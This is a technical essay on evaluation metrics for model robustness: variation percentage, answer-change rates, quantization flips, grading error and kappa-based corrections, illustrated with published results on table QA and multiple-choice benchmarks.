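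### Why wrong answers change more often

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why losses and gains nearly balance. They kept the questions the same and changed the model, mainly by quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Their "flips" metric is VP measured after changing the model instead of the input.

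Across seven tasks, quantization mostly changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, while variation percentage (VP) reached 13.6%. One 4-bit method lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's accuracy on MMLU by 0.14 points, with a VP of 6.49%. About 3.3% of its answers changed from correct to incorrect, and 3.2% changed from incorrect to correct.

The explanation depends on the margin, the difference between the probabilities that a model gives to its first and second choices. Quantization shifts all the probabilities slightly. A small shift can swap the top two options only if they were already close, and they tend to be closer when the model is wrong. The table shows average margins on MMLU before quantization, and the share of right and wrong answers that changed under a different 4-bit method:

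| Model | Margin when right | Margin when wrong | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi 6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi 34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Wrong answers changed more often than right ones in all 25 combinations of model and method that Dutta and colleagues list. They say wrong answers changed at least twice as often, but this is true for 16 of the 25.

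A changed wrong answer becomes a gain only if it lands on the right option. With four options, a random switch would do so one time in three. The actual share for Llama 2 70B follows from the published figures:

- **Losses:** the model started with 63.17% of its answers right, and 5.0% of those changed, which is 3.2% of all questions.
- **Changed wrong answers:** the other 36.83% were wrong, and 13.2% of those changed, which is 4.9% of all questions.
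- **Gains:** Emd was −0.78 points and VP was 5.65%, so gains were (5.65 − 0.78) / 2 = 2.4% of all questions.

About half of the changed wrong answers therefore became right, probably because a model's second choice is often correct when its first is wrong. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI agents that use software tools. It reports that quantization promotes the original choice's closest competitor, and that only 0.18% of the resulting failures were new.

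Dutta and colleagues' account explains why the net change is small, but the change need not be zero. Llama 2 70B had 1.7 right answers for every wrong one, so its accuracy would have stayed level only if its gain rate had been 1.7 times its loss rate, or about 8.6%. The gain rate was 6.6%, so accuracy fell. Accuracy on MMLU fell in all 15 combinations of the five chat models with three 4-bit methods, by between 0.14 and 2.07 points.

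The balance between losses and gains should also depend on the size of the disturbance. A small disturbance changes answers only where the right option is narrowly ahead of or behind its strongest rival. There should be about as many narrowly right answers as narrowly wrong ones, so if the disturbance is as likely to help the right option as to hurt it, losses and gains will be similar. A large disturbance also changes answers where the gap is wide. An accurate model has many more of those right than wrong, so it loses more than it gains. For example, one 8-bit method changed the base version of Llama 2 7B drastically, with a VP of 28.53% on MMLU. Losses were 18.3% and gains 10.3%, so accuracy fell by 8.02 points.

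### Later tests of the margin explanation

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the account on reward models, which score candidate answers so that another system can choose between them. Each decision in their main test is between two answers, so changing a wrong decision always makes it right. They model quantization as random noise added to the margin:

Probability of a change = Φ(−|m| / σ)

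Here m is the original margin, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula gives a 50% chance of a change at a margin of zero, 16% at a margin of σ, and 2.3% at 2σ.

In 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, between 89% and 100% of the changes occurred at margins below two σ. Small margins thus identified the fragile decisions well, but the exact bell-curve formula was less reliable at predicting how many would change. It overestimated the number of changes in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%. For general language models acting as judges, it sometimes underestimated the number, and in one case it predicted 23.6% changes where Shewale and colleagues observed 37.6%.

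*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) gives more direct evidence about near-ties by examining individual word choices in two language models that fill in words in parallel. When the margin was below 0.1, quantization changed 47% of the choices in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% of a coin toss.

The evidence that losses and gains balance is more mixed. With one 4-bit method, a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B had 60 losses and 59 gains in 2,985 decisions. The full-precision model had made about 2,639 right decisions and 346 wrong ones, so the 4-bit version changed 2.3% of the right ones and 17% of the wrong ones. The other three methods changed more of this model's decisions, with 136 losses and 72 gains, 128 and 82, and 200 and 74, as expected if larger disturbances favour losses. But a 4-billion-parameter model had 25 losses and 12 gains with a VP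 of only 1.24%, so a small disturbance does not guarantee balance. Losses exceeded gains in all 24 combinations that Shewale and colleagues report for this test, although in five of them the difference was well within chance.

With many more decisions, the changes in each direction can cancel almost exactly. *Chinese Decision* (2026) introduces three small language models that choose between listed options, and compares them with their 8-bit versions on 307,900 decisions. For each model, between 948 and 1,240 decisions changed from right to wrong, and a number in the same range changed from wrong to right. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points, or about 55 decisions.

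Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, show that the number of answers changed by the same disturbance can depend heavily on the questions. They rounded the weights of a 421-million-parameter decision model to 4 bits. The model changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those in its training, but 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks. The margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the top two options, was below 1 for 4% of the familiar questions and 59% of the public ones. Of the 171 changed decisions on the public questions, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and 71 went from one wrong option to another. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.5 points, even though VP was 12.5%. Losses and gains could balance more easily here because the model was right on only 36.8% of these questions, so it had more wrong answers to correct than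 right ones to lose.

All of these tests alter the model. For altered inputs, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove part of the margin account for any classifier that scores each class and chooses the highest. Suppose the winning class leads by a margin m. Another class can overtake it only if the winner's score falls, the other's rises, or both, by at least m in total. It follows that:

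m ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the list of changes in all the scores, and ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A large margin therefore protects an answer unless the perturbation moves the scores a long way. The inequality is a necessary condition for a change and says nothing about its direction. But in tests on image classifiers, Kalita and Singh found that among unaltered images with similar margins, the size of the movement barely distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones.

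The findings on irrelevant text only partly fit this account. Answers to uncertain questions did change more, as it predicts. But when Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty and change on separate answers, the correlation was 0.21, about half the maximum of roughly 0.43 that measurement noise would allow. Much of what makes a particular answer change is therefore still unexplained. The changes were also repeatable for a given model, so they were not random on each run. The near-balance requires only that, over many questions, the direction in which the text shifts answers is mostly unrelated to which answer is right. This condition failed for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, where irrelevant text raised accuracy by 8.5 points.

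### Measuring the shift in probabilities directly

If small shifts in probability cause the changes, a measure of those shifts should track VP. Dutta and colleagues used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Its rank correlation with VP was 0.981 across the combinations of model and method on MMLU. Neither measure falls to zero just because losses and gains cancel.

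Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, argues that total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some options to others, is a better guide than KL divergence to how many choices change. In 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of word choices that changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio also compared pairs of compression methods, tested on different models and texts, whose shares of changed choices differed by at least 10%. KL divergence ranked the pair in the wrong order in 11% of cases, and total variation did so in 1%.

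But neither measure can replace counting the changes. Khan and Tiwari found that total variation worked well on familiar questions when they rounded a model's weights, but not when they deleted some of its layers. Deleting layers made the model much less confident while mostly preserving the order of its options, and the ratio of changed decisions to total variation was only 0.07. These measures also count every shift equally, whether it moves probability towards the right answer or away from it.

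### When is level accuracy enough?

Suppose a company wants to know how many of next month's questions a model will answer correctly. If those questions resemble the test set and every error is equally serious, overall accuracy is enough. Replacing 50 old errors with 50 new ones leaves the total unchanged. Dutta and colleagues agree that accuracy may be sufficient when the task closely resembles the benchmark, and they describe flips as "only a warning" that behaviour has changed.

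Many changes also have little practical effect. Shewale and colleagues used full-precision and quantized reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems. Across six comparisons, the two versions picked different solutions for 14.6% to 65.7% of the problems, but the final answer differed for only 2.6% to 9.6%, because different solutions often led to the same answer. They point out that changing a decision does no harm if it was already a guess.

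There is more reason to look beyond accuracy when the model will be used for tasks other than the test. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade longer conversations on a ten-point scale. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B scored 7.02 and the original scored 7.43, although their MMLU accuracies differed by less than one point. But the 4-bit version of Llama 2 13B scored higher than its original, 6.81 against 6.52. Dutta and colleagues attribute such improvements in smaller models to noise in the grading. The test had only 80 two-part questions, so noise could also explain some of the declines.

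Harmful and helpful changes that balance on an ordinary benchmark can also become unbalanced when someone is trying to exploit the system. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones for each of 1,260 problems. In one model family, a 4-bit method caused 146 harmful changes and 54 helpful ones. Another 4-bit method had the opposite effect in a second family, so the direction has to be tested for each combination of method and model family.

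Individual reversals matter most when gains for one person cannot make up for losses to another. If irrelevant text in a file changes the decision on a benefit claim, correcting a mistake in someone else's case does not help the claimant. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI agents, where one changed step may trigger an irreversible action or affect every later step. Someone replacing a model that already works in a larger system may care most about how many correct answers stay correct. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) measures this as "correctness agreement", which is C2C / N. Subtracting it from the original accuracy gives the share of all answers that changed from correct to incorrect.

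An operator who cannot prevent reversals may still be able to identify which decisions are likely to change. Khan and Tiwari compressed their model in six ways and sorted its decisions by the original model's confidence. On average, 23.4% of the decisions in the least confident fifth changed, compared with 2.62% in the most confident fifth. Sending the least confident cases to a person would catch a disproportionate share of the changes. If a model does not report its probabilities, the operator can estimate its confidence by asking each question several times, which multiplies the cost of running the model.

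## Which changes does variation percentage miss or misdescribe?

Variation percentage (VP) compares whether a system's answers are correct before and after a perturbation, so it misses a change from one wrong answer to another. It also counts an unchanged answer as a variation if the perturbation changes the correct answer.

### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After a perturbation, it gets 6 of those 60 wrong, corrects 4 of its 40 wrong answers, and replaces another 20 wrong answers with different wrong ones. Its answer-change rate, the share of instances whose predicted answer differs after perturbation, is 30%. But VP is only (6 + 4) / 100 = 10%, and Emd is −2 points.

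This is why Yang and colleagues call VP a lower bound. Published figures also give an upper bound. If each question has a single acceptable answer, which the perturbation does not alter, an answer that was correct both times cannot have changed. Any other answer might have. So:

- Correct both times: C2C / N = (A0 + A1 − VP) / 2
- VP ≤ answer-change rate ≤ 1 − C2C / N

GPT-3.5, for example, had a VP of 11.31% on WikiTableQuestions tables with shuffled rows. It answered 71.77% of the questions correctly both before and after the shuffle, so it changed between 11.31% and 28.23% of its answers.

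The range of possible change is much wider on a hard dataset. SCITAB contains claims about tables from scientific papers, and the larger models that Bhandari and colleagues tested were right on only 9.8% of them. Rearranging the rows gave a VP of 8.0%. Only about 5% of the answers were correct both times, and VP leaves out any change between two wrong answers, so the models may have changed anywhere from 8% to 95% of their answers. Bhandari and colleagues nevertheless take the low VP as a sign of greater robustness.

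Dutta and colleagues exclude wrong-to-wrong changes for two reasons. First, when a model writes its answer freely, two versions of the model rarely produce exactly the same text, so counting every difference would inflate the result. Second, on multiple-choice questions, users may care less about a change from one wrong option to another.

They also report how much the exclusion matters. Including these changes would raise their flip counts by 19% on HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), 41% on ARC (school science questions) and 43% on MMLU. These are relative increases, so a VP of 10% on MMLU would become an answer-change rate of about 14%. For one 4-bit compression method on MMLU, the figures for each model are:

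| Model | Accuracy before | VP | Answer-change rate | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.21% | 10.65% | 16.63% | 56% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.54% | 8.09% | 12.58% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.17% | 5.65% | 8.08% | 43% |
| Yi 6B | 62.95% | 10.90% | 15.37% | 41% |
| Yi 34B | 74.89% | 7.44% | 9.38% | 26% |

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Yi 6B has a slightly higher variation percentage (VP) than Llama 2 7B, but Llama 2 7B changed more of its answers. The two measures are also easy to confuse. An appendix by Dutta and colleagues reports "flips" of 4.6% and 8.1% for two compressed versions of Llama 2 70B. These are the answer-change rates, while the VPs are 3.32% and 5.65%.

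The first reason for the exclusion is a text-matching problem, which researchers can reduce by treating "5" and "5 dollars" as the same answer when comparing predictions. The second reason holds only if all wrong answers are equally bad. If a system first recommends a slightly low dose of a medicine and then a dose ten times too high, VP does not count the change. Users who don't know the right answer will also notice an inconsistency even when both answers are wrong.

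The answer-change rate also has the practical advantage of needing no reference answers. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade other models' output, uses a label-free measure because most grading tasks have no established correct verdicts.

### Yes/no questions

VP and the answer-change rate are equal when there are only two possible answers, because every changed answer then changes correctness. *TIVS* (Qiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models that answer questions about images. Such a model converts an image into a sequence of visual tokens, each a list of numbers. Qiao and colleagues shuffled the tokens and asked a small model, TinyLLaVA, 192 yes/no questions from POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture.

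Over three random orders, accuracy fell by 0.17 points on average and the model changed 4.69% of its answers. Because the questions are binary, the variation percentage is also 4.69%. That is 27 changes in 576 comparisons, of which 14 must be from correct to incorrect and 13 from incorrect to correct.

The equality holds because Qiao and colleagues compare only the model's scores for "yes" and "no". If the model could also answer "I can't tell", it could switch from a wrong answer to a refusal, which would still count as wrong. With more possible answers, the two measures can differ widely. Qiao and colleagues also tested the model on 48 short-answer questions about charts, and it got 8 right both with and without shuffling. They don't report an answer-change rate for this test, so readers can't tell whether the model kept or replaced its 40 wrong answers.

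### When the correct answer changes

VP is a lower bound on changed answers only if the reference answer stays the same. In some of FREB-TQA's changed-value tests, annotators edited a table so that the question had a new correct answer. For a question that the system first answered correctly, there are then three possible outcomes:

| Second answer | Did the answer change? | Does it add to VP? |
|---|---|---|
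| The new correct answer | Yes | No |
| The old answer again | No | Yes |
| A different wrong answer | Yes | Yes |

If every edit changes the correct answer, a perfect system would change all its answers and have a variation percentage (VP) of zero. A system that ignored the edits would change none of its answers, yet its VP would include every answer that was right before the edits.

On TAT-QA, Zhou and colleagues report a VP for GPT-3.5 of 26.82% when the edits changed the correct answer and 14.71% when they did not. The 12.11-point difference is not simply the share of old answers that GPT-3.5 repeated, because the two sets of edits may differ in difficulty and VP also includes questions that went from wrong to correct. Zhou and colleagues give no Emd for these tests, so readers cannot separate these gains from the losses.

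GPT-3.5 cannot have ignored the edits altogether. It answered 46.37% of the questions correctly on the shortened tables that the annotators then edited. Even if every change in the 26.82% was from right to wrong, it must have found the new correct answer for the remaining 19.55%. That is at least 42% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

Binder's two VPs on TAT-QA were almost the same, at 9.50% and 8.19%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this stability to the program that runs Binder's queries, because it calculates with whatever values the table contains.

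*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) reports the two abilities separately. A model has "responsive" self-consistency if it changes its answer when the input requires a different one, and "robust" self-consistency if it keeps its answer when the perturbation should not matter. When the questions themselves were altered, nearly all the models were highly responsive but much less robust. Their flip rates often exceeded 20% even for perturbations of zero strength.

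The same work warns that a model may keep its answer because it memorised the question and answer during training, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model understood the edit was irrelevant. When an edit changes the correct answer, it is more informative to count how many answers after the edit match the new reference answer, the old one, or neither. Matches with the old answer may point to memorisation or a failure to read the edited cell, while answers that match neither are more likely to be mistakes in reading or calculation.

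### When the answer is no longer in the table

When a researcher deletes the information needed to answer each question, a system that relies entirely on the table should lose all its correct answers and gain none. Its Emd would be −A0 and its VP would be A0, where A0 is its accuracy before the deletion.

Binder's accuracy on TAT-QA fell from 37.65% to zero when Zhou and colleagues replaced the whole table. No wrong answers can have become correct, so VP must also have been 37.65%. That figure would be alarming if they had only shuffled the rows, but it is the best possible one here, because a model that relies on the table should lose all its correct answers when the table is replaced.

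A bigger fall is not always better, though, because it also depends on how many correct answers the system had to lose. On WikiTableQuestions, the accuracies were:

| System | Original table | Whole table replaced | Only relevant cells deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTab | 58.12% | 7.76% | 12.55% |
| TAPAS | 47.02% | 2.80% | 8.21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.06% | 6.95% | 16.52% |

Without the table, OmniTab's accuracy fell by 50.36 points and TAPAS's by 44.22, yet OmniTab still gave the reference answer more often than TAPAS. The remaining accuracy is a better measure of how often a system can answer correctly without the table. All six systems in this test scored higher with only the relevant cells deleted than with no table. The other cells may have contained clues, or the deletion may have missed some relevant cells.

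VP can also include gains that are not corrections based on the table. Bhandari and colleagues removed the correct answer from WikiTableQuestions tables in what they call a null-value test. The larger models then had an accuracy of 7%, an Emd of −28 points and a VP of 35%, which implies losses of 31.5% and gains of 3.5%. The published figures are rounded, but roughly half of the models' remaining correct answers were to questions they had got wrong when the answer was in the table. The models may have remembered these answers, inferred them from other cells or guessed.

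VP should equal the starting accuracy when no predictions remain correct. For the larger models on SCITAB without tables, Bhandari and colleagues report an accuracy of zero and an Emd of −9.8 points, which implies a VP of 9.8%, but they give 11.3%.

Neither metric distinguishes between good and bad ways of losing a correct answer. A system goes from correct to wrong whether it replies that the table does not contain the information or invents a plausible venue for the 1998 Asian Games. Someone running such a test needs to count refusals separately.

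### Errors in grading

Exact match can score a change in an answer's format as a change in its correctness. Suppose the reference answer is "Bangkok, Thailand" for both the original table and a shuffled version. If a model answers "Bangkok, Thailand" for the original and "Bangkok" for the shuffled version, exact match scores the second answer as wrong, although the model probably found the same cell both times.

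Grading may also explain an odd result for the larger models. When Bhandari and colleagues replaced correct answers with false ones such as "Beijing", Emd was −14 points and VP was 40%, so the gains were 13%, twice the 6.5% found when they rearranged the rows. They had asked ChatGPT for one-word replacements, and a model is more likely to match a single word exactly. Some of the models' answers to the original questions may have been graded wrong when they were correct but incomplete. Bhandari and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they name their reliance on exact match as a limitation.

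Random grading errors affect VP much more than Emd. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on a share e of answers, equally often for right and wrong ones, and its errors before and after the perturbation are independent. Then:

- Measured Emd = (1 − 2e) × true Emd
- Measured VP = true VP + 2e(1 − e) × (1 − 2 × true VP)

With a grader error rate of 3%, a true Emd of −4 points becomes −3.8 on average, but a true VP of 10% becomes 14.7%, and a true VP of zero becomes 5.8%. If the grader instead makes the same mistake on both answers, it does not create a false change. A fixed set of rules always gives the same text the same verdict, so it creates false changes only when the two answers are worded differently, which a perturbation can easily cause.

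Many benchmarks first use a regular expression, a type of text pattern, to find the answer in a model's reply. *ABCD* (2026) searches for the words "answer is", then tries looser patterns and the full text of each option. The first pattern worked on more than 95% of replies from most models, but on only about 70% to 80% of replies from two DeepSeek models. The later patterns recover some of the remaining answers, so the final extraction rates are higher.

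If a model produces no answer, *ABCD* chooses one at random, so correctness can change even when the model fails to answer both times. With ten options, a random choice is right 10% of the time, so the chance of such a change is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Marking both replies as wrong would avoid this.

A high extraction rate is not enough to show that grading is accurate. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes between replies where the pattern extracts nothing and replies where the extracted text does not match the reference. Both problems lowered measured accuracy for a broad set of models. Google's Gemma 3 models mostly followed the required format, but they still lost many points on questions about a given text because their answers were too wordy to match.

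### How much apparent instability comes from grading?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that grading accounts for most of the sensitivity to prompt wording that earlier studies reported. It compares rule-based scoring with scoring by a language model that checks each reply. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the ranking of open-source models varied greatly between prompts under rule-based scoring, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. With the language model as grader, the correlation was 0.92. Average accuracy was also higher, which suggests that the rules had rejected valid answers. Well-designed rules worked about as well as the model grader, so a language model is not necessarily needed to fix the problem.

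These results are a good reason to distrust large changes in accuracy under crude rules. They do not show that individual answers stayed the same, because a model's accuracy and rank can remain unchanged when many newly wrong answers are offset by newly correct ones.

*perturber* (2026) found such cancellation without extracting answers from text, by taking the option that the evaluated model scored highest as its answer. It made small edits that users could make by accident to ARC-Challenge questions and left the answer options unchanged. One type of edit, "confusable words", barely changed any model's accuracy but changed around fifty of each model's answers. For the twelve examples of harmful changes that the paper lists, a separate language model judged that the original and edited questions had the same meaning.

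This rules out extraction errors as the cause, but it doesn't fully answer the objection because critics also blame scoring based on option probabilities, as *JudgeSense* points out. A stronger test would have models write out their answers, grade both versions carefully and count the changes.

Using a model as the grader adds another source of variation. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests graders of AI agents' use of software tools, small changes to the grading prompt could shift a grader's alignment score by 1 to 5 points. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, shifted the score of one grader, Qwen3-32B, by at most 0.6 points on 3,771 records. *AgentJudgeBench* treats 0.6 points as an upper limit on variation between runs. But this is a net change, like Emd, and many more individual verdicts may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

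*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examines individual verdicts on a very small sample of ten questions. Two graders each chose the better of two responses to every question, 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. GPT-4o-mini's majority choice was the same under both prompts for eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for seven. Choosing between two responses is often a matter of taste, so graders should be more consistent when they check an answer against a reference. Still, someone measuring VP should use the same grader and grading prompt before and after the perturbation.

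Human checks can show how far to trust a grader. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, compares pattern matching and a model grader with one person's judgments of whether 1,200 answers matched their references. The answers came from three models, each given 100 questions from each of four datasets. To check variation percentage, the person would need to judge both answers to each question, because agreement on single answers does not show whether the grader's errors repeat or differ between the two runs. Reading only the questions whose verdict changed takes less work and catches false changes, but it misses real changes where the grader gave both answers the same verdict.

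### The same answer for a different reason

Even with perfect grading, comparing final answers misses changes in how a model reaches them. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), models had to give an answer at successive points in their written reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, a model's answer changed briefly and then changed back about three times per reasoning trace. If the final answer is the same before and after a perturbation, neither VP nor the answer-change rate reflects these reversals.

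These reversals occur within a single run, so they are not in themselves effects of a perturbation. But they mean that two runs with the same final answer can differ considerably in their intermediate steps. These differences matter when people rely on the written reasoning as well as the answer, for example when an auditor checks how a system calculated a total. Measuring them would require comparing the intermediate answers or the cells that the system used in each run.

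## Can variation percentages be compared between systems of different accuracy?

A variation percentage (VP) of 8% is low for a system that gets half its answers right and very high for one that gets 95% right. Accuracy limits how many answers can change between correct and wrong, so a system may have a lower VP only because fewer of its answers could change this way.

### The range that accuracy allows

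VP can't be smaller than the size of Emd. It also has an upper limit, which follows from VP = A0 + A1 − 2C, where C is the share of questions that a system answers correctly both before and after the perturbation. C can't be negative, so VP is at most A0 + A1. If the two accuracies add up to more than 100%, the two sets of correct answers must overlap by at least A0 + A1 − 1, which limits VP to 2 − A0 − A1. Therefore:

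|Emd| ≤ VP ≤ the smaller of A0 + A1 and 2 − A0 − A1

A system whose accuracy falls from 90% to 86% must have a VP between 4% and 24%. If accuracy is 50% both before and after the perturbation, VP can be anything from 0% to 100%. If it is 97% both times, VP can't exceed 6%, because at most 3% of the answers can change from wrong to right, and the same number must change from right to wrong. The limit is also 6% when accuracy is 3% both times.

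In the tests with meaningless text, GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0%, which shows this floor effect. Its accuracy was 3.8% without the text and 3.6% with it, so instability, which has the same upper limit as VP, could not have exceeded 7.4%. On MMLU-Pro, its instability was 4.3%, but the limit was 44% because accuracy was 78.0% in both conditions. Relative to these limits, GPT-4.1 was slightly less stable on the exam (14%) than on MMLU-Pro (10%). Zhang and colleagues contrast the exam result with GPT-5.5's instability of 2.4% on SimpleQA, which means more because accuracy was 50.0% and almost any amount of change was possible.

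### How many changes would chance produce?

The upper limit is an extreme case in which the system gets as few questions as possible right both times. A more useful yardstick is the VP that would result if correctness before and after the perturbation were independent, so that knowing a system got a question right the first time told us nothing about the second. The chance of a loss would then be A0 × (1 − A1), and the chance of a gain would be A1 × (1 − A0):

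Expected VP = A0 × (1 − A1) + A1 × (1 − A0)

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, compares the observed VP with this value:

Kappa = 1 − (VP / expected VP)

Kappa is 1 if no answer changes correctness, 0 if as many change as under independence, and negative if even more do. The table shows what one value of kappa means at different accuracies, assuming that accuracy is the same before and after:

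| Accuracy | Highest possible VP | Expected VP | VP when kappa is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 40% | 32% | 8% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

Yan and colleagues made half of this correction. They divided their negative flip rate by the product of the old model's accuracy and the new model's error rate, which is the first term of the expected VP. For the network they trained twice, the full formula gives an expected VP of 42.2%. The observed VP of 12.83% is 30% of that, so kappa is 0.70.

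Bhandari and colleagues found a VP of 8.0% on SCITAB and 19% on WikiTableQuestions, but their larger models were right on fewer than 10% of the SCITAB claims. After the correction for chance, the models were no steadier on SCITAB, with a kappa of about 0.5 compared with slightly under 0.6 on WikiTableQuestions.

### Two systems with the same VP and different kappas

In the TAT-QA part of FREB-TQA, Zhou and colleagues report nearly identical VPs for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 when the rows are shuffled. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

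| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | VP | Expected VP | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTab | 82.75% | 80.04% | 8.77% | 30.3% | 0.71 |
| TAPAS | 56.14% | 52.12% | 10.04% | 49.7% | 0.80 |
| TAPEX | 78.65% | 75.22% | 10.53% | 35.5% | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.56% | 72.50% | 15.50% | 38.9% | 0.60 |
| LLaMA2 | 67.25% | 64.20% | 15.56% | 45.1% | 0.65 |
| Binder | 67.02% | 64.97% | 16.73% | 44.9% | 0.63 |

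GPT-3.5 was more accurate than LLaMA2, so chance alone would have changed fewer of its answers. The two have the same VP, so GPT-3.5 has the lower kappa, and it drops from fourth by VP to last by kappa. OmniTab and TAPAS swap the top two places.

These kappas are approximate because they come from averages over five shuffles, not from each shuffle separately. They are also uncertain because the TAT-QA part has at most 114 questions. For a single shuffle of 114 questions, a rough 95% interval around GPT-3.5's kappa would be about 0.34 wide. Using five shuffles narrows the interval only somewhat, because they all reuse the same questions. A gap of 0.05 between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 could easily be due to the choice of questions.

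### Error consistency

Vision researchers use the same statistic to compare two different observers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) asked whether neural networks and people recognise objects in the same way. Two equally accurate observers may fail on different images, so *Beyond accuracy* measures the fraction of images on which both are right or both are wrong. This is 1 − VP, with the two observers in place of the two runs. Two very accurate observers will agree on most images by chance, so the paper corrects for this with kappa and calls the result error consistency.

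One experiment used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people, but was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks probably used strategies similar to each other's but different from people's.

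A kappa near zero is plausible between a person and a machine, but it would be highly unusual for one system reading the same table twice. A kappa above zero is therefore expected in a perturbation test. Kappa is useful there for comparing systems or datasets, and a system that ignores row order should score 1.

### Where kappa becomes unreliable

Kappa does not completely remove the influence of accuracy. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a large difference between two accuracies forces kappa down. In an extreme case, Binder kept only 3 of its 127 correct answers when WikiTableQuestions tables were transposed, and it gained no new ones. Its kappa is 0.01, the highest value those two accuracies allow. A low kappa after a large fall in accuracy therefore mostly repeats what Emd already shows.

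Klein and colleagues prove that, when the two accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of responses that one observer would have to copy from the other if the rest were independent draws at the same accuracy. In a perturbation test, a system would have a kappa of 0.75 if it kept its first result on three quarters of the questions and independently drew a new one, at the same accuracy, on the rest.

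When accuracy is close to 100%, kappa depends on very few questions. Suppose a system makes two errors on 200 questions before a perturbation and two after it. If it gets the same two questions wrong both times, kappa is 1. If only one question is wrong both times, kappa is 0.49, and if none is, kappa is −0.01. If neither run has any errors, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If exactly one run is perfect, kappa is 0 no matter how few errors the other run has.

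Klein and colleagues measured this uncertainty by bootstrapping, or resampling the existing results many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa each time. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. With fewer trials and accuracy near 0% or 100%, the estimates were also too low on average. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and accuracy of around 75%, no higher than 90%.

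They then recalculated published comparisons of 52 vision models with people. The main finding held, since people still agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, which ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been the second most consistent with people. Studies of perturbed tables often have fewer questions than these experiments had images, so their kappa rankings need intervals at least as much.

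### Do accurate models change fewer answers?

Accuracy limits VP, but accurate models may also be steadier in their own right, in which case the correction could remove a real difference between models. Park and Lee (2026) provide the broadest evidence on this in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, using 41 openly available models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under every letter. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes at least once.

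In one example, the question is which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in all four rotations. It was right when A was "heat" and wrong the other three times, so the question counts as a flip.

The flip rate isn't VP, because it includes changes from one wrong option to another and covers more than two versions of the question. This also means that low accuracy does not limit it, since a model that is always wrong can still choose a different wrong option each time. High accuracy does. Every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer, so with K options and an average accuracy of A:

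Flip rate ≤ the smaller of 1 and K × (1 − A)

With four options, a model with 90% accuracy can change its answer on at most 40% of the questions, while a model with 75% accuracy or lower can change its answer on all of them. With two options, VP is at most 2 × (1 − A) for a system whose accuracy A is above 50%.

The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across all pairs of model and benchmark. To find out how much of this the cap could explain, Ok and colleagues divided each flip rate by its cap and shuffled these ratios among the pairs. This keeps the limits in place but breaks any other link with accuracy:

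| Pairs of model and benchmark | Observed correlation | Median after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | −0.74 | −0.76 |
| Four options, accuracy above 75% | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Four options, accuracy 75% or below | −0.88 | 0.00 |
| Ten options | −0.98 | 0.00 |

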